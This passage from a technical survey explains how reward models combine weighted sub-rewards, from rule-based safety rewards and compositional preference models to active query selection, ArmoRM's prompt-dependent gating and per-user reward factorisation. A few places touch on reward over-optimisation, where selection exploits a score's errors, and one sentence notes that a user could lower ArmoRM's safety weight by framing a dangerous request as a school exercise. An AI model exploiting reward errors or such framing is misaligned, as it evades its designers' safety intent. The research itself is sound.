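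The posterior is most useful when answers are few or expensive. With thousands of informative answers, it usually becomes so narrow that a single list of weights is enough. Some methods also need the posterior to choose the next question. With dozens of weights, the computer has to approximate it by drawing samples.

### Weights fitted to a written policy

OpenAI used the hinge loss to train a chatbot to follow a safety policy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons, that judged only how helpful a response was. On requests that the chatbot should refuse, it did not separate good refusals from forbidden answers. The team kept its score and added a weighted sum to it:

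$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_{i} w_i \phi_i.$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature that a language model grades. Most are probabilities that a statement about the response is true, for example that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. Others are probabilities that the response belongs to one of five broad classes, from ideal to disallowed. The features differ across the policy's three types of response, with 20 for firm refusals, 23 for gentle refusals to people at risk of self-harm, and 18 for responses to requests that the chatbot should answer. The class probabilities are products of statement probabilities, so the features overlap heavily and individual weights are hard to interpret.

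A language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the policy called for a refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The written rules, rather than people, ranked the responses, and the weights were then fitted to try to score every better response at least one point above every worse one. People did write the policy, and researchers labelled 518 responses to improve the grader's instructions. The weights therefore reflect what the policy requires, and this experiment did not test whether users or the public would make the same choices.

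About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, which is plausible with so few unknowns. The fit takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. Mu and colleagues regularised it with the strongest penalty that did not increase errors on held-out rankings.

The size of the weights matters more here than in the robot example. The helpfulness score has a fixed scale, so larger weights let the policy override it more often. The team also tried setting the weights by hand, equally spaced from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one. A mid-sized model trained this way refused in the ideal style only 3 per cent of the time. The figure was 68 per cent with weights ten times larger and 77 per cent with fitted weights. Both hand-set versions also refused more safe requests than the fitted one.

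The main comparison was with a model trained on human safety ratings. Team members who knew the policy well judged the responses without seeing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based reward removed most of the needless refusals but let some unsafe responses through. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, an automated check found no disallowed content in 96.0 per cent of the rule-based model's responses, compared with 99.8 per cent for the model trained on human data. Mu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one score, which is 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the human-data model. But that score weights the two equally,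 and a company that considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

The human-data model was also a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the test, because too few of the rated examples showed that refusing a safe request was wrong. The team added such examples by hand before running the comparison. The gap therefore depends partly on how well people assembled the human data.

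### Weights fitted to human choices

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted weights to people's own choices in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They took 20,000 comparisons from each of two collections, one of chatbot answers and one of replies to online posts. A language model scored every response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factual accuracy, readability and enough detail. Response length was the fourteenth feature. The team standardised the scores, subtracted one response's scores from the other's in each comparison, and fitted a regularised logistic regression to the differences. They compared the result with a standard preference model, a network trained to predict the choices directly from the text.

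To test how much each method depended on its data, they trained two copies on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses, then checked whether the other copy scored that response as highly. The two weighted sums continued to give similar scores, while the standard models' scores diverged. About 500 comparisons were enough to make the weighted sums consistent. The weighted sums also stayed closer to independent preference models trained on larger datasets, which is a useful check because two copies can agree and still share a mistake.

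Go and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation, which happens when selecting hard for a high score finds responses that exploit the score's errors. They used an existing preference model in place of the human, so that they knew the "true" score of every response. They trained each method on that model's choices, used it to select the best of more and more responses, and measured whether the true score rose with the learned one. With the same underlying language model, the rank correlation for the weighted sum was 0.93 on both the chatbot data and the online posts, while for the standard model it was 0.67 on the chatbot data and 0.06 on the posts. A version with GPT-3.5 as grader reached 0.98 or more on both datasets, but it selected from at most 16 responses, which is a much easier test.

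The team also asked Claude 2, a language model that had not scored the features, to compare the response each method ranked best of 16 with one picked at random. On the chatbot data, the weighted sum's choice won 74 per cent of the time and the standard model's 59 per cent. On the online posts, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

Most of this advantage over the standard model may come from using a capable language model to score helpfulness, and only a small part from combining features. The helpfulness score alone won 71 per cent of the time on the chatbot data. An existing preference model trained on larger and more varied datasets won 83 per cent, so a network can make up the difference if there are enough comparisons.

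The fitted weights also depended on the grader. The table shows some of these weights for the chatbot data, where a higher score on any feature is meant to be better.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 as grader | Flan-T5 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
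| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

Both columns use the same human choices and the same wording of the features. The weights for detail and accuracy hardly changed, but the weight for readability went from positive to negative. Most of the features rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight from one to another and still predict well. The last row therefore does not show that people dislike readable answers.

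### Do people compare summed reward?

All these fits assume that people compare the reward that each option collects. For short clips this may be wrong, because people can see where a clip is heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, which is how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. If chance plays no part in the task,

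$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \bigl[\text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end})\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that situation onwards. A low-regret clip can contain little reward if it ends in a good position.

Fitting preferences based on regret as if they were based on summed reward can badly distort the weights. Suppose two clips of the delivery robot begin at the same place. In the first, the robot drives fast towards a pedestrian, and the clip stops before it reaches her. In the second, it slows down and begins to swing wide. The reward profiles are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.7), with equal clearance because nobody is close yet. The resident prefers the second clip because she can see what is about to happen in the first.

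The difference vector is (−0.4, 0), so no positive speed weight can account for her choice, and the fitted weight is negative, which implies that she dislikes speed. Suppose that the best continuation scores (0.5, 0.2) after the first clip and (0.5, 0.8) after the second. Including the continuations changes the difference vector to (−0.4, 0.6). Her answer then only requires a speed weight below 0.6, which is consistent with everything she said earlier, so the mistaken assumption had made her concern for clearance look like a dislike of speed.

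Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions with 50 people recruited online. The participants learned a simple game in which a delivery van pays for each step, earns 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. They then compared pairs of three-step clips, giving 1,812 usable answers. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each model's predictions. The average prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret.

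They also fitted a model that could weight the three parts of regret freely. Relative to a weight of 1 on the reward during the clip, the value of the end position had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start had −0.53. Those two weights would both be 0 under summed reward, and 1 and −1 under regret. People therefore counted the end position almost as much as the reward, but corrected only about half as much as regret requires for how good the start was. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to the predictions.

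The choice of assumption could also determine whether the trained van worked. The regret model learned a reward from the first 1,437 answers, and the best policy for that reward scored 0.999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random driving. The summed-reward model's best policy scored −12.7. Much of that failure comes from the gap described earlier, because both clips in a pair always had the same number of steps and the summed-reward model could not learn the penalty for a step from the answers. When the team added pairs in which one clip ended early, both models did nearly perfectly on the full data, though the regret model still did better with fewer answers.

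Using regret makes the weights harder to fit. The value of a position depends on the best continuation, which changes with the weights, so the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Knox and colleagues approximated the values using a stored set of policies, but their prediction error still rose and fell during training. The assumption that people compare by regret can also be wrong. In simulations, fitting a regret model to answers based on summed reward did worse than fitting a summed-reward model to answers based on regret.

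*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but a flexible model is fitted as if they judged by summed reward, the model learns the optimal advantage, a measure of how much worse each action is than the best one available. Always taking the action with the highest advantage is the best policy, so the mistake can be harmless in the original task. This may help explain why assuming summed reward often works in practice. But advantage depends on which actions are available in that task, and it is generally not a weighted sum of the sub-rewards. Weights fitted to it may therefore mislead a designer who reads them as trade-off rates or uses them in another task.

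For the delivery robot, the problem can be solved by comparing clips that start in the same place and run until the trip is over. No reward is then left to collect, so the two assumptions lead to the same prediction as long as outcomes don't depend on chance. Language models mostly avoid the problem for a similar reason. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the differences largely disappear when people compare single complete responses. They could return when people judge part of a longer conversation.

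Designers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, and in another experiment trained them to judge by one or the other. Both methods brought people's choices close to the intended model, but the first requires knowing the reward in advance. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. When trained participants moved on to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because the training had tired them.

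## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A designer who learns weights from comparisons also has to decide which pairs to show people. A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information, enough to halve the range of plausible weights. A badly chosen question, such as whether people prefer route B or route C from earlier, yields no information about the weights.

### Answers as cuts

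Suppose for now that the resident never makes a mistake. Her speed weight lies between 0 and 1, and routes A and B tie at 0.556, so choosing B rules out every weight above that. The best next question would compare two routes that tie near 0.278, the middle of the remaining range. A pair in which one route gains 0.5 in speed and gives up 0.2 in clearance would work well, because it ties at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. If every answer halves the range, seven answers locate her weight to within a hundredth.

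With three sub-rewards, the simplex is a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line whose position depends on the difference vector. More sub-rewards require more answers. Shrinking the plausible region to a hundredth of its width in every direction takes at least 20 perfect answers for four sub-rewards, and at least 585 for the 89 rubric items that Gaebler and colleagues used. Random questions take more answers, because their cuts miss the plausible region more often as it shrinks.

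### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of comparisons with a method called volume removal. A computer draws a sample of weight lists from the posterior distribution. For each candidate pair, it calculates how probable each answer would be under each sampled list. Updating on an answer multiplies each list's plausibility by the probability of that answer under that list, so every answer reduces the total plausibility. The computer shows the pair that should reduce the total most on average, updates the posterior with the person's answer and repeats the process. It chooses one question at a time, without planning later ones, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable.

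Let $\bar p$ be the probability that the person picks the first option, averaged over the sampled lists. The expected share of the posterior removed is

$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1 - \bar p)^2,$$

which reaches its maximum of one half when $\bar p$ is one half. The method therefore favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. In simulated driving, it approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions this way.

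However, an answer can also be unpredictable because the question is pointless. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that comparing two identical behaviours maximises the method's objective. Under every list of weights, each answer has a 50% chance, so either answer halves the plausibility of every list. This removes half the total plausibility but leaves the lists exactly as plausible relative to one another as before. The method had worked in practice because the computer's search usually settled on a pair that was not the true maximum.

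Nearly identical pairs also score well under volume removal. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method selects 4.9 and 5.1 for the person to compare. A perfect judge's answer would halve the range, but a real person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

### Information gain

Bıyık's group replaced volume removal with information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, it equals

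$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(q \mid w, Q)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the weights were known, which reflects the person's own hesitation. A good question has a large first term and a small second one: the designer can't guess the answer, but the person can give it confidently.

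The two methods can differ widely in the delivery robot example. Suppose the sample contains speed weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the designer multiplies the weights by 20, as before.

| Question | Average chance of the first option | Share of posterior removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | 57% | 0.491 | 0.66 bits |
| The same trade-off, with differences a tenth as large | 52% | 0.499 | 0.03 bits |
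| B or an exact copy of B | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. Information gain takes no longer to calculate, since it uses the same sampled lists and probabilities.

The method judges how easy a question is using the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference in total reward matters. A person might still struggle to compare two routes that differ in six ways, even if one is much better overall. The researchers acknowledge that an inaccurate model of the person limits how well the method works.

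### Simulated and human answers

Bıyık's group tested both methods in four simulated environments: an abstract control problem, a car on a road, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each, they generated 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a noisy person's answers. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones:

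$$\frac{w \cdot w^{*}}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert w^{*} \rVert}.$$

Alignment is 1 when the two lists of weights point in the same direction. Information gain raised alignment faster in all four environments. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the researchers could not measure alignment or wrong answers with real people. Instead, they asked 15 people about the simulated car and tosser, and 12 about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, although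 this difference was statistically significant only for the car and the tosser. For those two tasks, participants then compared the best behaviour under each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the behaviour from information gain. This preference matters more than the ease ratings, because easy questions are of little use if they produce worse behaviour.

Starting from a demonstration can reduce the number of questions needed. In a follow-up article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), one demonstration followed by 10 questions achieved the same alignment in simulated driving as 30 questions alone. More demonstrations did not always help. For the simulated arm, which is hard to control well, three gave worse results than one. In a separate study with a physical arm, 15 people preferred a system that combined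 one demonstration with 15 volume-removal questions to one that used five demonstrations alone. However, they did not find the combined system easier to use, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### "About equal" and when to stop

People can also be allowed to answer "about equal". If the resident says this about A and B, her speed weight is probably near 0.556, so the answer keeps a band around the cut rather than one side of it. (Saying that two options are incomparable is a different answer.) To model it, Bıyık's group add a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person notices:

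$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R(\text{B}) - R(\text{A}))}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(\text{A})\,P(\text{B}).$$

With $\delta = 1$, a person who values both routes equally answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. If B is better by three points of reward, this falls to 10 per cent. In the simulations, offering this option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Some of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, since discarding them slowed learning in three of the four environments.

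To decide when to stop, the designer gives each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and subtracts it from the question's information gain. Questioning ends when every remaining question has an information gain smaller than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the designer should ask the resident to compare A with B but not the pair whose differences are a tenth as large.

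The researchers present this stopping rule as optimal, but their proof assumes that an answer never makes a later question worth more than the best one available now. A surprising answer can do that by reopening a matter that had seemed settled, so the rule is best treated as a sensible guide. In the 2019 paper, they also claimed that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık and colleagues dropped that claim in 2020, noting that information gain lacks the mathematical property the claim requires.

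### Batches

Preparing several questions at once reduces waiting and lets several people answer in parallel, but the later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to the earlier ones. Taking the ten most informative pairs works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another, so the answers after the first add little.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) avoid asking near-duplicate questions. Their program shortlists the 200 most informative pairs, finds the two pairs with the most similar difference vectors, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten pairs remain. Ten people each answered 150 questions about the simulated car and 150 about the tosser. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing. The learned weights also reflected differences between people, such as one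 participant's preference for hitting the other car over leaving the road.

A later method uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are informative and unlike each other. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, tested it on 100 simulated people per task, none of whom made mistakes. It beat the other batch methods in four of five environments. Preparing a question took about three seconds, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when the computer designed each one separately. Part of that saving comes from choosing among 500,000 ready-made pairs, whereas the slower method had to construct new behaviours.

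### Questions about behaviour rather than weights

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour. If A, B and C are the only routes, the robot takes B for every speed weight below 0.556. Once the resident has chosen B over A, learning her weight more precisely can't change what the robot does.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore choose questions by how costly a mistake would be. Here regret measures how badly a planned path performs, not how people judge clips. Take two weight lists that both fit the answers so far, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the best paths under each. If $c$ is the cost of a path, the regret of planning with the first list when the second is correct is

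$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{c(P, w_Q)}{c(Q, w_Q)}.$$

A value of 1 means the mistake does no harm. The method adds the regret in both directions, counts plausible lists of weights more heavily, and shows the person the two paths with the highest total. Whichever path the person rejects, the answer counts against a potentially serious mistake. The two paths also tend to be easy to tell apart, because each is much worse than the other under one of the lists. In simulations, the method learned good behaviour with fewer questions than a leading alternative.

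Wilde and colleagues also criticise alignment as a measure of success. When they drew 3,000 random weight lists for a simulated car, the errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. A large error in the weights can therefore be harmless, while a small one can change the car's manoeuvre. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* includes both regret and information gain, recommend regret for finding the best behaviour rather than the underlying reward. A designer who wants to read the weights as trade-off rates still has reason to use information gain.

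### Comparing groups of behaviours

A single clip can misrepresent the weights that produced it. For example, a robot trained to be careful may still bump into something in one house. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) therefore had people compare groups of clips of a robot searching a simulated home for an object. The five sub-rewards cover time, path length, exploration of the house, inspection of objects and safety. All the clips in a group come from the same weights, and each answer rules out a region of weights around those of the group the person rejected.

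The researchers compared the learned weights with weights that experts had set for five scenarios, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps. They then showed evaluators a scenario and two clips, one made for that scenario and one for another, and recorded how often the evaluators chose the right one, against the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

| Clips per group | Answers | Alignment with experts' weights | Right clip chosen |
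|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.358 | 55% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.935 | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.862 | 59% |

Each row involves 100 clips, so comparing clips in groups means people give fewer answers but watch just as much. Comparing single clips took 500 answers to reach an alignment of 0.897.

The single-clip result is suspiciously poor. Weighting all five sub-rewards equally, without any questions, would score at least 0.447 against any set of non-negative weights. The fitted weights were also extremely concentrated, which suggests that nearly all the weight went to one sub-reward, often the wrong one. Some of the advantage of groups may therefore come from how the researchers fitted the weights rather than from the questions. The evaluators' choices are a fairer test, and the gain on that test was modest. Weights that ChatGPT proposed from a written description of the scenario scored 60 per cent, better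 than groups of five.

### Questions for language models

All these experiments used robots or simulated machines with at most six sub-rewards, so they don't show how many comparisons careful selection would save when fitting dozens of weights for a language model. Selection is in some ways easier for a language model, because a designer can generate thousands of responses in advance and have a grading model score them. Every difference vector is then known before anyone judges a pair. The designer could also pick out the rare pairs that differ on rubric items that hardly vary, such as most of the items Gaebler and colleagues left out.

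Needing fewer comparisons matters less when they are already plentiful, since Go and colleagues found that a few hundred ordinary ones can be enough. Selecting comparisons also makes the data unrepresentative. If a weighted sum only approximates what people want, weights fitted to unusual pairs may predict ordinary choices badly. A designer can check for this by testing the fitted weights on randomly chosen pairs that were held out from the fitting.

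## Fixed, context-dependent and nonlinear ways of combining rewards

Before fitting anything, a designer has to decide which lists of weights the fit may return. That choice affects which preferences the reward can represent, how many comparisons the fit needs and how easily anybody can read the result. For $m$ sub-rewards, the main options are:

| Form | Unknowns to fit | What it can represent | What a reader can learn |
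|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained weights | $m$ | Any fixed trade-off, including penalties, and how reliably people choose | Trade-off rates, signs and reliability |
| Unit-length weights | $m - 1$ | Any fixed trade-off, including penalties | Trade-off rates and signs |
| Signs fixed in advance | $m$ | Fixed trade-offs with the expected signs | Trade-off rates, though a zero may hide a contradiction |
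| Simplex | $m - 1$ | Fixed trade-offs among sub-rewards that can only help | Each sub-reward's share of the total |
| Weights that depend on the prompt | Often millions | Different trade-offs for different requests | A separate list for every prompt |
| Weights that depend on the user | About $m$ per user, plus any shared sub-rewards that need learning | Different trade-offs for different people | One list per person, if the sub-rewards have clear meanings |

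### Fixed weights

Ordinary logistic regression returns unconstrained weights. To get unit-length weights, the designer divides each weight by the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 10 and 10 become 0.71 and 0.71. This keeps the signs and ratios but discards the overall size, which the designer then has to fit separately to predict how reliably people choose. Fitting the weights freely and rescaling them afterwards is easier than constraining them during fitting, because weight vectors of unit length form the surface of a sphere, which is not a convex set.

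Fixing the signs adds information that would otherwise have to come from the comparisons, so it helps most when there are few of them. Fitting the delivery-robot resident's three answers with the strongest penalty on large weights gave speed a weight of −0.02. If the designer requires every weight to be at least zero, the best speed weight is exactly zero, and the problem stays convex. But an unexpected sign can also be a useful warning. When the resident judged clips by where the robot was heading, a negative weight on speed was the clue that the model's assumption about her answers was wrong. A sign constraint would have hidden this, so it makes sense to fit once without the constraint and check the signs first.

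The simplex fixes the signs and the total. Designers usually reach it in one of two ways. The softmax function turns any raw numbers $v_1, \dots, v_m$ into weights

$$w_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{v_1} + \dots + e^{v_m}},$$

which are always positive. Projection picks the nearest point on the simplex instead, by subtracting the same amount from every number and replacing negative results with zero. Suppose the raw numbers for speed, clearance and calm are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3. Softmax gives 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13, while projection gives 0.85, 0.15 and 0. Projection can therefore drop a sub-reward entirely, which makes a long list easier to read. Softmax only shrinks its weight.

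Neither method can penalise anything. Suppose two chatbot answers both score 0.8 on helpfulness, but one scores 0.3 on length and the other 0.9. On the simplex, the longer answer leads by 0.6 times the length weight, which is never negative. If people prefer the shorter answer, the best the fit can do is to give length no weight and call the pair a tie. To penalise length, the designer has to reverse the sub-reward first, for example by replacing length with one minus length. It can then only reward brevity. Including both versions allows either sign:

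$$w_1 \ell + w_2 (1 - \ell) = w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the length score. Only the difference between the two weights affects the ranking, so neither means much alone.

### ArmoRM's rating heads and length correction

Fixed weights apply the same trade-off to a mathematics question and a request for dangerous instructions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this was too rigid. Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses a small neural network, called a gating network, to output different weights for different prompts.

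The team started with a reward model from an earlier project, a version of the language model Llama 3 trained on human comparisons. They froze it and added 19 rating heads, each predicting one kind of rating for a response. Five heads predict the attributes of an earlier edition of HelpSteer2, five predict GPT-4's ratings for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness, one covers safety, five cover computer code, and three cover overall quality. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, so the team rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. No dataset had all 19 ratings, and the team left the missing ones out of training.

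Some heads overlap heavily, so the split of weight between them may mean little. Helpfulness, for example, appears twice because different judges rated it under different instructions.

Most of the heads also gave higher scores to longer answers. Because the gating network uses softmax, it could not cancel this by giving verbosity a negative weight. The team instead subtracted some of the verbosity score from every head:

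$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset. If $g_i(x)$ is the weight on head $i$ for prompt $x$, the final reward is

$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i' = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Bigl(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Bigr) r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The last term adds the verbosity penalty that the simplex constraint had ruled out. If two heads have $\lambda$ values of 0.6 and 0.2 and share the weight equally, each unit of verbosity lowers the combined reward by 0.4. Changing their shares can only move that penalty between 0.2 and 0.6. The size of the penalty therefore depends mainly on a correlation in a dataset, and people's comparisons can adjust it only within the range of the $\lambda$ values.

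That correlation is an average over many prompts. When somebody asks for a detailed explanation, a longer answer may deserve its higher score, but the correction still removes part of it. The combined reward can also still favour long answers, even if no corrected head does so on average, because the gating network may give a head more weight on the prompts where that head favours them.

### Training and testing the gating network

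The team froze the language model and the heads and trained only the gating network. Its input is the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and roughly six million adjustable numbers, compared with 19 for a fixed list of weights. The team fitted them with the Bradley–Terry model on about a million comparisons from ten datasets. Go and colleagues needed only about 500 comparisons to get consistent results from 14 fixed weights. The team also fitted one extra number that multiplies the whole reward, because weights that add up to one would otherwise keep every predicted probability close to 50%.

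ArmoRM was tested on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with one better and one worse response. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. The comparison below is between ArmoRM and the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its frozen network.

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
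| Harder chat questions | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

ArmoRM's overall score was close to the 89.3 of a reward model more than forty times its size. But the comparison does not show how much the gating network contributed, because ArmoRM also had the extra ratings, the length correction and more comparisons, and the published results do not include the same 19 heads with fixed weights. The overall score is a weighted average, and the older model did better in two of the five categories.

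RewardBench measures whether a reward model orders ready-made pairs of responses correctly. It doesn't test whether the gaps between scores are the right size, or what happens when a policy searches for responses that score highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using mostly new prompts from real users and having the reward model pick the one correct response out of four. Scores fell by about 20 points on average. The best model scored 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 on following precise instructions.

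Scores on the newer benchmark tracked how well reward models picked the best of several responses, but they predicted training results less reliably. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different family of language models than the policy, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best one to train with.

Researchers now also train policies directly on rubrics that a language model writes for each prompt, so the sub-rewards themselves vary between prompts. *RubricArmor* (2026) generated rubrics for 2,000 real user queries with several methods and trained three language models on each method's rubrics. Every method improved on the original models, and RubricArmor's own method ranked first on 13 of 15 measures.

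### Why there is no single trade-off rate

Suppose the delivery robot gives speed and clearance weights of 0.3 and 0.7 outside a school, and 0.9 and 0.1 on an empty road at night. Outside the school, it takes 2.33 units of speed to make up for one lost unit of clearance. On the empty road, it takes 0.11. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 and 0.4, and so a rate of 0.67, while averaging the two rates gives 1.22, but neither matches the rate the robot uses in either place.

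ArmoRM has the same difficulty, with 19 sub-rewards and an unlimited number of prompts. Nadaf (2026) notes that no single direction in ArmoRM's internal state corresponds to higher reward. By default, Nadaf's *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, instead uses the average direction of the 19 heads, which gives each head a weight of 1/19. The gating network may never output these weights for a real prompt.

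Each prompt still has a readable list of weights. The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights, and the trade-off between them is clear. A designer can print the weights for a sample of prompts and look for odd ones, but cannot check every prompt in advance. For instance, a user might lower the weight on safety by wording a dangerous request like a school exercise.

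One compromise is to define a few situations by hand and fit a separate set of weights for each. Mu and colleagues did something similar, using different features for firm refusals, gentle refusals and ordinary answers. That leaves three sets of weights to check rather than millions, but each request has to be classified correctly first.

Weights can also vary for reasons unrelated to what people want. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) raises the weight on whichever sub-reward is lagging during training. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) draws weights at random based on how confidently the language model predicts each word, then applies softmax. In both cases, the weights don't measure the rates at which people would trade one reward for another.

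### Weights for each user

Two people can want different answers to the same prompt, and one way to represent this is to give each person a separate list of weights over sub-rewards that everybody shares. For user $u$, prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y),$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are the shared sub-rewards. If these already exist, fitting a new user is an ordinary logistic regression with only a few unknowns. Recent work usually learns them too, from many users' comparisons, under the name reward factorisation.

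Learning the sub-rewards and their weights together is harder because the two are multiplied and both are unknown. The problem is no longer convex and has no unique answer. For example, doubling one sub-reward and halving every user's weight on it leaves every prediction the same. More generally, the learner can mix the sub-rewards together and adjust the weights to compensate. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduced the resulting instability by starting from a standard matrix decomposition of the users' choices and penalising large weights.

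Their weights can be negative, so someone who dislikes formal answers can have a negative weight on formality. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, so it needs another sub-reward that favours informality to represent that person. The shared sub-rewards can learn whatever overall scale fits best, but a careless user can't have smaller weights overall than a careful one, since everyone's weights have the same total.

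Shenfeld's group tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answers and versions adapted to those weights. They chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. This is encouraging for so few questions, especially since the shared sub-rewards came from simulated users. But the adapted answers were compared with default answers rather than with answers adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

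In a separate test, 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than about six shared sub-rewards brought little further improvement.

It is less clear how much personal weights improve predictions for real users. Bose's group reported large gains over a pooled model, which treats all users alike. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, averaged over training users and new users.

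| Users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled, Bose | LoRe, Bose | Pooled, Lee | LoRe, Lee | VRF, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Judges of Reddit summaries | 50 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM, chatbot users in many countries | About 4 (Bose), 10 (Lee) | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

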